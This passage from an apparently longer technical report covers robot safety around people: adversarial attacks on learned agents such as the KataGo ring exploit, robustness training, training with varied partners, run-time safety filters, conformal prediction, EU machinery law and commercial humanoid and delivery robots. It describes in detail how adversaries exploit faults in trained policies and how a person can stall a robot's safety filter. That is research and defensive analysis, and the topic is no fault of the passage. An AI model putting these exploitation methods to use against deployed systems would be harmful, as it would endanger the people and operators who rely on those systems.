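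Wang and colleagues then added a rule that blocks such passes and repeated the attack. The new adversary got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captured the ring. It was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won over 97% of games against a version that searched deeply enough to be superhuman. Human amateurs can beat the adversary, so it had learned to exploit a specific fault in KataGo rather than to play Go well. Human experts have used the same trick to beat several Go programs.

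Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether training could remove the fault. KataGo's developers had already added positions from the ring attack to its training games, and the resulting program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. They tested both defences with further adversaries.

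| Defence | Games won by the adversary | Adversary's compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on attack positions | 92% | 8% |
| Nine rounds, adversary from the last round | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, adversary trained separately | 81% | under 5% |

The separately trained adversary had no access to the program's intermediate versions. It won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, and fewer when KataGo searched further. The last-round adversary still won 42% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The defences therefore gave some protection, but not enough to stop an attack that takes little compute.

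Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with a different size, location or arrangement of stones inside it. People find these versions about equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general danger. Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat it too. They suspect self-play is the cause, because an agent that plays only against its equal may never explore such positions.

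### When preparing for the worst makes a robot worse

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because robustness should be easier to achieve there than in most settings. The program is already superhuman, the adversary has a limited set of legal moves, and guarding against the strongest opponent need not weaken ordinary play. Their failure to achieve it is therefore a bad sign for robots. But a Go attacker can play huge numbers of games against an exact copy of the victim, whereas a bystander gets only a few attempts, in person. A robot can also often stop without doing much harm, though the box-loading robots failed by stopping.

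Go is also *zero-sum*, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. KataGo's opponents always want it to lose, while most people want a robot to succeed or don't care. In a shared task, the worst partner can refuse to do their part, and practising with such a partner teaches a robot little about helping anyone else.

The corridor example shows a possible downside of this kind of preparation. Suppose the robot may meet people who always keep south, people who always keep north, and people who step in front of it whichever side it takes. The robot can commit to a side at once, wait, or watch briefly before deciding, but watching lowers its score by 1 point.

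| | Person keeps south | Person keeps north | Person blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot keeps north** | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Robot keeps south** | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| **Robot waits** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Robot watches, then decides** | 9 | 9 | 3 |

The first case is a robot that cannot watch the person. If it trains only with people who keep south, it learns to keep north, which earns 10 points with them. If it trains against the worst person, it learns to wait, which earns 4. Waiting earns 6 points less than keeping north with an ordinary person, but 14 more with a blocker. If a share q of people block and the rest keep south, keeping north earns an average of 10 − 20q, so waiting is better only if more than 30% of people block.

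A robot that watches the person avoids most of this trade-off. It takes the free side when the person keeps to one side, and waits when the person hovers in the middle. It earns 9 − 6q, where q is the share of people who block. That is more than it would earn by always keeping north if over about 7% of people block, and more than by always waiting if under about 83% do.

The robot's escape depends on the blocker behaving differently from a cooperative partner at the outset. If the blocker keeps south until the robot commits to north, then steps across, the robot ends up with −11, which is worse than if it had never watched the blocker. Cooperative people have no reason to hide their intentions like this, so recognising the partner should help more with ordinary variety among people than with a determined adversary.

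Designers can also limit the trade-off during training. Czempin and Gleave describe a driving study by Kuutti and colleagues, who trained a car against several adversarial vehicles at once. The adversaries got credit only for collisions the car could have prevented. An extra training term kept the car's policy close to one that imitated normal driving, because the best policy against hostile drivers might do badly in ordinary traffic.

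### Partners with different habits and skills

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained agents for the cooking game *Overcooked* to adjust to whoever they played with. In the first of the two stages of their method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, 32 agents learn separately by self-play, starting from different random weights so they can settle on different habits. The program saves each agent before training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end. This produces 96 partners, from beginners to experts, without extra training.

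The program then freezes all 96 partners and trains a new agent with partners drawn from this pool. Because the partners can't adapt, the new agent has to adapt to them. Its network has a memory, so it can base its actions on what the current partner has done so far.

Strouse and colleagues compared this agent with one that had trained only with the finished versions of the 32 partners. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game with unfamiliar partners.

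| Test partner | Trained with all versions | Trained with finished versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Agents with random weights | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The early versions were essential, even for working with partners who were not beginners. Adding partners with different network designs brought no further improvement.

In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents from every training method. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soup on average, and people preferred it to agents trained by self-play or with an imitation of human players. It also used both cooking pots about as evenly as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. This is good evidence that training with varied partners can prepare an agent for people it has never met. The comparison with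 the agent trained with an imitation of human players is less certain, because the researchers had only five recorded human games per kitchen and used half of that data to build the test partner. That agent might have performed better with more recordings.

All the partners in the pool were trained to maximise the same score, but *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* recommends including some partners with other preferences. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that more complex games may require an unrealistically large pool.

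Later methods try to create variety more deliberately. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains partners to score badly with one another, which pushes them towards different habits. In its *Overcooked* study, the resulting agent was the only one whose human partners outscored the average for people paired with a human expert, though the difference was barely statistically significant. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) uses a model that generates new partners and can learn from both simulated agents and a small amount of human play.

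Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that Fictitious Co-Play had been tested only in a virtual game. The game's simulated kitchen leaves out contact forces, sensor errors and the risk of injury. Strouse and colleagues also did not train an adversary against their finished agent, so it is unknown how easily one could exploit it.

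### Does robustness cost physical robots too much?

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, argue that robots lose too much of their ordinary performance when trained for robustness. Their four-wheeled robot follows a person at a distance of about one metre. One network recognises hand gestures that turn following on and off, and another uses a laser scan to select one of seven movements. With standard training, the second network completed all seven test scenarios, but the researchers could alter its laser readings so that it selected forward movement with a large object 10 centimetres ahead.

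They then retrained this network never to drive forward when the laser detected something within 20 centimetres in front of the robot. The training method can prove that the network obeys this rule for every scan in a chosen range. Widening the range made the rule stricter.

| Scans covered by the rule | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 7 of 7 |
| Three neighbouring beams under 20 cm, the rest up to 3 m | 5 of 7 |
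| One beam under 20 cm, the rest up to 3 m | 4 of 7 |
| One beam under 20 cm, the rest up to 4 m | 0 of 7 |

The network with the strictest rule chose the right movement for only 57% of its training examples. A better network that obeys the rule may therefore exist, and the training method may have failed to find it. The gesture network had a similar problem. It misread 2 gestures after standard training, 2 after training with very slightly altered images, and 18 after training with alterations twice as large, though still too small for a person to see.

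A follow-up by Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested 456 models on three robot tasks, using larger networks and newer training methods. These reduced the loss in ordinary accuracy, but it was still about ten times the gain from the improvements. In simulated driving, none of the networks trained to withstand tiny changes to images could handle autumn or night scenes, which were missing from their training data.

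Gu and colleagues repeat the conclusion that adversarial training is not ready for real robots, and list robustness to human adversaries as an open problem. But the networks in the 2021 robot study and the driving test learned from examples of correct behaviour, not through reinforcement learning, and the attacks altered their sensor readings, which a bystander can't do. The results therefore provide little evidence about the drawbacks of training with difficult people.

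Evidence is mixed on whether robustness training worsens performance under normal conditions. Pinto and colleagues' robots lost almost no performance in undisturbed tests, and He and colleagues' retrained scratching robot still succeeded every time with its normal partner. Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner, however, did worse against ordinary opponents. The loss probably depends on how tightly the defence constrains the network. A rule that must hold for every possible scan is far more restrictive than occasional practice with a hostile partner.

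Real people can also act as the opponent. In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019), users tried to disturb a robot arm's grip while it learned to grasp objects. The arm learned significantly more reliable grasps than one trained without a human adversary, because people exposed grips that only seemed secure. But the users could disturb the arm only in the ways the interface allowed, which were far more limited than what a child could do to a robot in a shopping centre.

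## What can safety limits guarantee while the robot is running?

A robot can fail a person by injuring them or by not finishing its task. The box-loading robots that froze in Lim and Soh's experiment hurt nobody, but they didn't finish loading the boxes. Most of the limits that engineers add to a working robot protect only against injury, so a robot that stops moving satisfies nearly all of them, even if a patient is waiting for it to bring a meal.

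### Keeping a distance and limiting force

Factory robots had safety limits before anyone trained robots with deep reinforcement learning. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people.

One method in the standard is *speed and separation monitoring*. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops early enough that the person cannot reach it while it is moving. In simplified form, the distance it needs is

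distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + stopping distance + measurement error

Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. In those 0.4 seconds the person covers 0.64 metres. The arm covers 0.10 metres before it brakes and 0.15 while braking. With 0.10 metres for measurement error, the system has to start reacting when the person is 0.99 metres away. A slower arm can let people come closer. At 0.25 m/s, with a stopping time of 0.1 seconds, it needs only 0.46 metres.

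The calculation holds only if the person moves no faster than assumed. Someone running at 4 m/s covers 1.6 metres in 0.4 seconds and would reach the first arm before it stopped. The distances are also impractical in a crowd. A robot that stayed 0.99 metres from people would hardly ever move in Trautman's dining hall, where there was nearly one person per square metre. A circle with that radius covers about 3 square metres, so about three people would usually be inside it.

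The alternative is *power and force limiting*, which allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can press or strike. The limits vary by body part. ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification behind the current rules, allowed up to 140 newtons when a robot clamps a hand and 65 newtons on the face. These limits protect healthy adults at work, but a dressing robot needs much lower ones, such as the 18-newton cut-off in one of the dressing studies.

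### How a barrier function filters an action

Engineers can enforce safety limits on a learned policy with a *safety filter*, a run-time component that changes or blocks actions that would break those limits. Gu and colleagues distinguish three designs. *Action masking* removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, *action replacement* swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one, and *action projection* moves an unsafe choice to a nearby safe action.

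A *control barrier function* is a common way to do the projection. The designer writes a function h of the state that is positive when the situation is safe and negative when it is not. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

where k is a positive constant. The value of h can fall quickly while it is large, but it has to fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it can't fall at all.

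Suppose a robot is driving straight towards a person who is standing still, and the robot must stay at least 1 metre away. The designer can use h = d − 1, where d is the distance between them in metres. When the robot drives at speed u, h falls at the rate u, so the condition becomes u ≤ k(d − 1). The table shows what the filter does with k = 1 per second if the policy always outputs a speed of 1.2 m/s.

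| Distance | h | Highest speed allowed | Speed after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.0 | 2.0 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.0 | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter does not change the policy's actions until the distance drops to 2.2 metres, then slows the robot smoothly. It does not depend on how the policy works or was trained, so the guarantee also holds for a policy that behaves strangely.

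A person who walks towards the robot at speed v also reduces h, so the condition becomes u ≤ k(d − 1) − v. At 1.8 metres from someone approaching at 1.3 m/s, the highest speed allowed is 0.8 − 1.3 = −0.5 m/s, so the robot has to back away. If there is a wall behind it, or if it cannot reverse, like the service robot in *TASC*, no action meets the condition and the guarantee no longer holds. Applying the filter also requires v, which means predicting what the person will do.

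### Choosing an action when the sensors may be wrong

A filter can also fail if the robot measures the person's position incorrectly. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) presents a defence against errors up to a known size ε. A network estimates the return from each possible action, and the program calculates a lower bound on each estimate over every position within ε of the measured one. The robot then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

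For example, driving straight on might have a value of 0.9 if the pedestrian is where the sensor puts them, but −0.2 if they are 10 centimetres to the left. Veering might have a value of 0.7 and never fall below 0.6. An ordinary policy would drive straight on because 0.9 is higher than 0.7, while the defended one would veer because its worst case is better.

The program passes a range of inputs through the network one layer at a time, so it doesn't have to test every position. For example, if x lies between 1 and 2, then 2x − 3 lies between −1 and 1, and a unit that turns negative numbers into zero outputs something between 0 and 1. Where a unit's input range includes zero, the program encloses its output between two straight lines. This can make the final bound lower than the true minimum, but never higher. Lütjens and colleagues needed about 20 milliseconds to choose among 11 headings.

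In simulation, Lütjens and colleagues altered the robot's reading of another agent's position, either at random or to make the robot choose the worst action. The defended robot had fewer collisions as ε, the range of error it guarded against, increased. But above an ε of about 0.1, its return fell sharply because it "ran away" from the other agent and never reached its goal. Lütjens and colleagues suspect that such a wide range includes positions far from the training data, where the network's value estimates are wrong. They add that even with perfect estimates, the robot might flee or stop if every action could lead to a collision.

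This defence does not protect against an observed adversary, because ε limits the difference between the measured position and the true one. In the box-loading task, the robots received the person's exact position, so the correct ε was zero. With ε at zero, the defended robot considers only the true position, so it chooses exactly as it would without the defence. A larger ε doesn't help either, because it would have to cover much of the map to include both the places where the person walked in training and the far corner where an adversary loiters. The certificate also relies on the network's values being correct, and an adversary looks for positions where they are wrong.

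### Adding a forecast of the person

Yao and colleagues used conformal prediction during training to teach a robot how much room to leave. Other groups use forecasts of people's movements in a filter that works while the robot is running.

*Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Busellato, Cunico and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep a robot arm away from a person's hand by predicting the hand's movement. A small network predicts the palm's next positions and how uncertain each prediction is. A barrier function then keeps the hand, modelled as a sphere, apart from the arm's last link and tool, modelled as a cylinder. The required distance grows with the uncertainty. This is meant to avoid the unnecessary braking caused by planning for the fastest possible hand. Tests on a full-size arm used either a human operator or, when the motion had to be repeatable, a mock-up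 hand moved by a second robot. Busellato and colleagues report about a tenth as many violations of the safety distance as with existing barrier functions. But if the network underestimates its uncertainty, the barrier function would let the arm come too close.

*Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2024) instead sets the margin from past errors in the barrier value, correcting it after each step much as Yao and colleagues' method does. This guarantees a chosen average success rate, minus a correction that shrinks as the run gets longer. With a 10% target for misses, a starting value of 10% and a learning rate of 0.05, the formula guarantees a success rate of 84% over 50 steps but only 60% over 10. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* lists this among methods for human-facing settings,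 but Zhou and colleagues tested it on simulated groups of robots, where the uncertainty was about the robots' own movements.

Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, control the size of the errors as well as their frequency. If λ is the margin, the loss at each step is

max(0, prediction error − λ)

With errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 and a margin of 0.4, only the last error exceeds the margin, by 0.4, so the average loss over the four is 0.1. The program picks the smallest margin that keeps this average below a chosen level. It does this for many simulated encounters, then trains a network to predict the margin for the current situation.

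The method was tested in two kinds of simulation. In one, a single person approached the robot head-on and passed on a randomly chosen side. In the other, a model trained on recordings of pedestrians generated crowds. The table compares the method with a filter that ignores forecast errors and one that always uses the same margin.

| Filter | Collisions, one person | Reached goal, one person | Collisions, crowd | Reached goal, crowd |
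|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Adjusted margin | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

The fixed margin ranks first if we count only collisions in the test with one person, but the robot using it failed to reach its goal in 86 of 100 runs. In the crowd, the more cautious fixed margin led to more collisions than the adjusted one.

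Gonzales and colleagues aimed for 99% safety and acknowledge that they did not quite reach it because the network's margins are imperfect. The proof of a 99% guarantee also requires adding at least 1 to the margin λ, because an average loss of 0.01 still allows the loss to exceed 1 on up to 1% of steps. The tested filter appears to use λ alone. The pedestrian recordings included no robots, so they do not show how people respond to one.

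### Checking every movement before it starts

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) use a different kind of filter in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*. Before each movement, their program plans the movement and a full stop immediately after it. It then calculates all the space that the robot and the person could each occupy until the robot has stopped. The robot makes the movement only if the two spaces don't overlap. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan that passed the check, which also ends in a stop. A robot that starts from rest therefore always has a checked way to stop.

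The system uses cameras to predict the space a person may occupy. One network finds 13 joints of the body, and another forecasts where each will be over the next ten frames, or 0.4 seconds. Conformal prediction then puts a sphere around each forecast position, which should contain the joint 99.99% of the time. The median sphere had less than a seventh of the volume needed when assuming a person can move at 2 m/s in any direction, so the robot has to stop less often.

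Thumm and colleagues also estimated how often the system would fail dangerously. Safety engineers use this rate to grade control systems, and the common target for robots that work with people is *performance level d*, fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The program makes 900,000 checks an hour. In 1.3% of the test forecasts, at least one joint was outside its sphere, which would mean about 11,700 wrong forecasts an hour. Almost all are harmless because the person is nowhere near the robot's path. When Thumm and colleagues replayed the wrong forecasts at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot, only 4 led to a collision that the check had missed, or about 0.18 dangerous failures per million hours. After allowing for sampling error, they give an upper limit of 0.95, just inside the target.

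The figure applies only to the people and placements in the test. The simulated person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. Someone who stayed there for the whole hour would raise the upper limit roughly 26-fold, to about 25 per million hours. Thumm and colleagues also removed recordings in which any body part moved faster than 2 m/s, so the test leaves out sudden lunges. They describe the result as necessary but not sufficient for level d, which also requires backup hardware and protection against software faults. In every test with a real arm, the robot stopped before the operator could reach it, though Thumm and colleagues do not give the number of tests.

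### Why coverage can fail once the robot reacts

Conformal prediction assumes that new errors come from the same source as the old ones. Yu points out that a robot breaks this assumption by acting on its forecasts, because its movement changes what the person does next. Suppose engineers record people in a corridor walking past a robot that keeps moving, and find that 95% of forecasts are correct to within 0.45 metres. They then program the robot to stop whenever someone might come that close. People who would have walked straight on now hesitate or step around it. The old errors no longer show how accurate the forecasts will be, even though the people and the corridor are the same.

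Spheres calibrated on one person can also miss more often than intended on another. Thumm and colleagues calibrated theirs on one actor, aiming to miss 1 joint position in 10,000. When they tested the spheres on a different actor, the rate was 1.6 in 10,000.

There is a further problem even if the assumption holds. A 95% guarantee applies to one forecast, but a robot needs its forecasts to hold throughout an encounter. If each step has a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the chances. This sum is called a *union bound*. For 50 steps it gives

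50 × 5% = 250%

The bound reaches 100% at 20 steps, which is two seconds for a robot that updates ten times a second, so it gives no information about all 50 steps. The chance of getting through those 50 steps without an error would be about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) if errors were independent, but 95% if they all occurred in the same encounters. The guarantee for single steps doesn't establish which case is closer to the truth. Gonzales and colleagues' target has the same weakness, because a 1% chance of violation at each step would allow a violation in up to 80% of their 80-step encounters.

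Yu describes four possible remedies meant to support a proof of stability, which would show that the robot's errors stay bounded over time. The remedies also apply to coverage in general.

- **Calibrate on whole paths.** Engineers score each recorded path by its worst step, so that the region covers every step at the chosen rate. Thumm and colleagues tried this with their forecasts. The share of forecasts with any joint outside its sphere fell from 1.3% to 0.05%, but the median volume rose more than fourfold.
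- **Use a guarantee that holds at all times at once.** Some statistical methods provide this without adding up the errors for each step. Yu considers it the most promising approach in theory but knows of no attempt to use it for robots that work with people.
- **Accept an average.** Adaptive methods like Zhou and colleagues' do not assume that new errors resemble old ones. Yu expects this approach to produce the first results, though with a weaker conclusion.
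- **Record people's reactions to random robot movements.** The calibration data then include the robot's effect on people. The random movements have to be safe, so engineers need a filter before they can collect the data to build a better one.

A guarantee on the average miss rate is weak protection against a hostile person. If the method allows one miss in 20 steps, someone can move predictably for 19 steps and lunge on the twentieth without violating the guarantee. Calibrating on whole paths doesn't solve this unless the recordings include people who behave that way.

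### What EU law requires of learned safety functions

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It has special rules for safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An independent *notified body*, an organisation that an EU country has authorised for this work, must assess these functions. The control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The manufacturer must make it possible to record data about the system's safety decisions.

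The term "self-evolving" may or may not cover a network that stops learning before the robot is sold. This matters less if the learned part does not perform the safety function. A learned policy can choose bad actions, but a conventional distance monitor that overrides it still prevents injury. In Thumm and colleagues' system, learned networks estimate where the person might be, so the safety function depends on machine learning.

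### How a person can hold a safe robot in place

A person can stop a robot that has a working safety filter by walking up and standing in its way, without finding a flaw in its policy. In the barrier example, the robot's permitted speed falls to zero when they stand 1 metre in front of it. If it turns to go round them, they can step across, as people did with Liu and colleagues' TurtleBot. Better training can't solve this when the only way forward is past the person, because the filter overrides whatever the policy outputs.

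Designers can reduce how often the robot has to stop completely. Another version of the filter that Thumm and colleagues use allows contact as long as the robot's kinetic energy is too low to cause pain or injury. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so a robot that halves its speed has a quarter of the energy and may be able to keep moving beside someone. A robot can also ask people to move. Gu and colleagues describe robots and pedestrians signalling to each other to step aside, which may be enough when somebody is in the way by accident.

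A separate program can check whether the robot is making progress. If the robot has got no closer to its goal for, say, 30 seconds, the program can try another route, switch to a different job or call a member of staff. Its commands should pass through the same safety filter so that they never weaken the limit. Such a program would also have detected the frozen box-loading robots, which had no safety reason to stop. If it records whether the filter was active, engineers can tell whether a person was blocking the robot or its policy had failed.

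A robot can also prevent some abuse by moving away early. In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, Brščić and colleagues gave a shopping-centre robot a statistical model of when children were likely to abuse it, and it moved away before they started, which reduced the abuse. But people can use a robot's habit of retreating to drive it into a corner.

None of these measures can move a person who refuses to leave, and a robot that pushed past that person would break the limit that protects everyone else. If stopping could harm someone, for instance because the robot is holding a patient's arm or bringing medicine, the designer has to provide a way to release the arm or deliver the medicine without the robot.

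## Which learned robots work around people today, and do they share the weakness?

Each robot in Lim and Soh's box-loading experiment ran a single network that received every position and chose every movement. Many robots that companies now use in streets, warehouses and factories combine several programs. One keeps the robot upright, another decides what its hands do, and in some cases a person may steer from a distance. A bystander who doesn't touch the robot can directly disturb only the parts of the system that sense the bystander.

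### Paid work, pilots and demonstrations

Delivery robots meet the public most often. Starship Technologies reports eleven million autonomous deliveries and 24 million kilometres travelled in seven countries, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026). In Chicago, Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics deliver food under a city pilot programme that runs until May 2027, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*. Press accounts of these robots do not establish how the companies trained them or whether a person was driving. IBTimes Singapore's *Counting the Collisions* describes Coco's robots as remotely piloted, while ZDNet Korea's *배송 로봇, 도심 한복판서 ‘충돌’* groups them with autonomous ones.

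Humanoid robots are less widely used commercially. Metavert's company profile *Agility Robotics* lists the logistics firm GXO and the clothing company Spanx as users of Digit, a warehouse humanoid. Agility unveiled a new version, Digit 5, on 15 September 2026, which is meant to move loads alongside employees, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robot humanoïde Digit 5* (2026). Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms, about twice the weight Metavert lists for the earlier model, so it would be more dangerous if it fell near someone.

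BMW has completed a pilot with a humanoid robot and started a second project at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Torka's press release, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, the robot, Figure 02, spent ten months of 2025 inserting sheet-metal parts for welding, helping to build more than 30,000 cars. Its successor, Figure 03, sorts parts into trolleys, which vehicles take to the assembly staff. Torka does not say how close employees come to the robot. Figure, the manufacturer, calls the new work a "first demonstration" in *F.03 Arrives at BMW*.

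Humanoid robots for the home are at the trial stage. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports Figure's own results from 30 unfamiliar homes, where its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials. The care robots described earlier are further from use, at the laboratory stage or earlier.

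### Which parts learned by trial and error

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the control system that Figure 03 runs at BMW. It has three layers:

- System 2 interprets the scene and the instruction, and sets goals.
- System 1 takes in camera images, touch and joint positions, and sets a target for every joint 200 times a second.
- System 0 turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced.

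Figure trained System 0 by reinforcement learning, in more than 200,000 parallel simulations, to reproduce over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion. System 0 receives only the state of the robot's joints and the motion of its base. Figure does not say how it trained System 1, the layer that sees people and chooses the robot's movements.

Digit also has a learned controller for its whole body. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes a recurrent network with fewer than a million weights, trained for three or four days on decades of simulated time. Agility explained in The Robot Report that it uses reinforcement learning to teach Digit to recover its footing when something pushes it or catches on it.

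Four-legged robots followed the same route earlier. Tang and colleagues list ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics among the companies that have reported using deep reinforcement learning to control such robots, for jobs such as inspection, delivery and rescue. Researchers first tested these methods on robots that walked "blind", using only the sensors in their own bodies. Later controllers also use depth images or maps of the terrain, which help on stairs.

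In these products, deep reinforcement learning is documented mostly for balance and walking. Choosing what to do near a person is a separate task, and companies disclose much less about how they train robots for it.

### How reinforcement learning refines a vision-language-action model

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motion. Engineers usually start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it to imitate people who steer robots through tasks. A robot trained this way can't do much better than the people it imitates. Its small mistakes also lead it into situations that no demonstration covered, where it makes larger mistakes.

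In *π∗0.6* (2025), Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to improve such a model after it had learned from demonstrations. Their method, RECAP, repeats three steps.

First, the robot attempts the task, and people record whether each attempt succeeded. An operator watches some of the attempts and takes over when the robot goes wrong. The robot loses 1 point per step and a large fixed number of points if it fails.

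Second, a value function learns to predict the return, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps still to go. The advantage of a stretch of movement is

advantage = rewards during the stretch + value after it − value before it

Suppose the network predicts that a shirt will take another 1,000 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 900 more. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = +50, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction. If a sleeve had slipped and the second prediction had been 1,100, the advantage would have been −150.

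Third, the main model trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with a line of text added to its input. This line labels an action's advantage as positive if it exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise, except that the operator's corrections always count as positive. When the robot works, the model's input includes the positive label, which prompts it to produce the kind of action that went better than expected.

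PPO would instead compare each action's probability under the old and new policies, but the way this model generates motion makes those probabilities hard to compute. Amin and colleagues trained a version of PPO on the same data and had to keep its updates very small to keep training stable. With that version, the robot folded far fewer garments per hour.

The method worked well on the tasks its developers chose. Practice on the robot more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate for making espresso and folding a varied pile of laundry. Two rounds of 300 attempts raised the hourly output of folded T-shirts and shorts by 50%. The box task used more data, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Its output fell after the first round but reached twice the starting level after the second. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours and folded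 laundry in a new home for over two hours.

In an experiment that resembles training against an adversary, Amin and colleagues laid a T-shirt flat in a way that often made the earlier policy fail. The robot practised from that starting point and, after two rounds of 600 attempts, succeeded 97% of the time. The method can therefore remove a known failure. However, the test began from the same layout as the practice, and Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner still lost to new adversaries.

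Other groups add reinforcement learning in different ways. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) lists methods that adjust the model directly, that freeze it and train a correction on top, or that, like RECAP, put a value signal in its input. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines more varied training experience with reinforcement learning and reports better results than existing methods in unfamiliar conditions.

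### Which parts can a bystander reach?

| Part | How it learned | Does it receive images of people? |
|---|---|---|
| Figure's balance controller (System 0) | Reinforcement learning in simulation | No |
| Digit's balance controller | Reinforcement learning in simulation | Unclear |
| Figure's task policy (System 1) | Not stated | Yes |
| Amin and colleagues' task policy | Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | Yes, if they are in view |
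| Delivery robots' navigation | Not established | Yes, on robots that navigate by camera |

Figure's balance controller cannot fail directly in the way that Lim and Soh found, because a person loitering across the room changes none of its inputs. But System 1 does see the person, and it sets the targets that the balance controller follows, so the person can still affect how the robot walks.

Digit may not have this protection. NVIDIA, whose simulator Agility uses, describes training in which "perception data stays in the loop" so that Digit learns how vision and motion interact. A four-legged robot that maps the ground ahead might also treat a bystander's feet as terrain, and only a test could show whether that disrupts its gait.

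Physical contact can disturb any balance controller. NVIDIA describes thousands of scripted tests for Digit that vary floor friction, aisle width and the force of shoves. A person who chooses when and where to push is a harder test than a script. An unplanned force was also blamed when a Unitree H1, a Chinese humanoid, began to thrash about during a public event. The organisers said a safety cable near its head had interfered with balance algorithms designed for a robot that moves freely, according to DCNews' *Un robot de livrări a provocat un accident de autobuz*. The article does not establish whether those algorithms were learned.

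A task policy that sees people is more like the box-loading robots, because its actions can depend on a person who has nothing to do with the task. The strongest reason to expect it to do better is its broader training. Amin and colleagues' model learned from web images and tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, so a person at the edge of the picture is probably more familiar to it than a person in a far corner was to the box-loading robots.

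Figure's home trials suggest that broad data helps. A model trained with the company's dataset of human behaviour completed 56% of trials, while the same kind of model trained without it completed 9%. But these percentages measure how well a robot copes with unfamiliar homes, not unfamiliar people. The cooking agents that failed in new kitchens showed that variety of one kind need not help with the other.

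Refinement by reinforcement learning could also narrow the range of situations a robot handles well, because the robot practices one task under the conditions where the company collects data. If nobody reaches across the table during practice, the robot learns nothing from the rewards about how to respond to a hand there. An operator's corrections could provide this training, but only for events that happen while the operator is watching.

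Some newer models change their behaviour during use. *VLRLA* (2026) describes a robot whose weights stay fixed while its input includes a history of its observations, actions and rewards. It succeeds more often as this history grows. Such a robot might stop repeating an action that a bystander had made useless. But the bystander would also affect the experience the robot adapts from, which could help or harm the robot.

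The success rates reported by Figure and by Amin and colleagues do not isolate the effect of a person walking past, an arm reaching in or an object moving unexpectedly. They also do not come from training an adversarial person against the finished robot, so they do not measure how exploitable it is. They are not evidence either way on whether a bystander could disable these robots from a distance.

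### Injuries and obstructions on the street

The most fully explained accident happened in Tallinn, Estonia, in October 2026. A Starship robot used by the delivery company Bolt entered a crossing on a red light, and a bus driver braked hard to avoid it. Up to nine passengers were hurt, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*.

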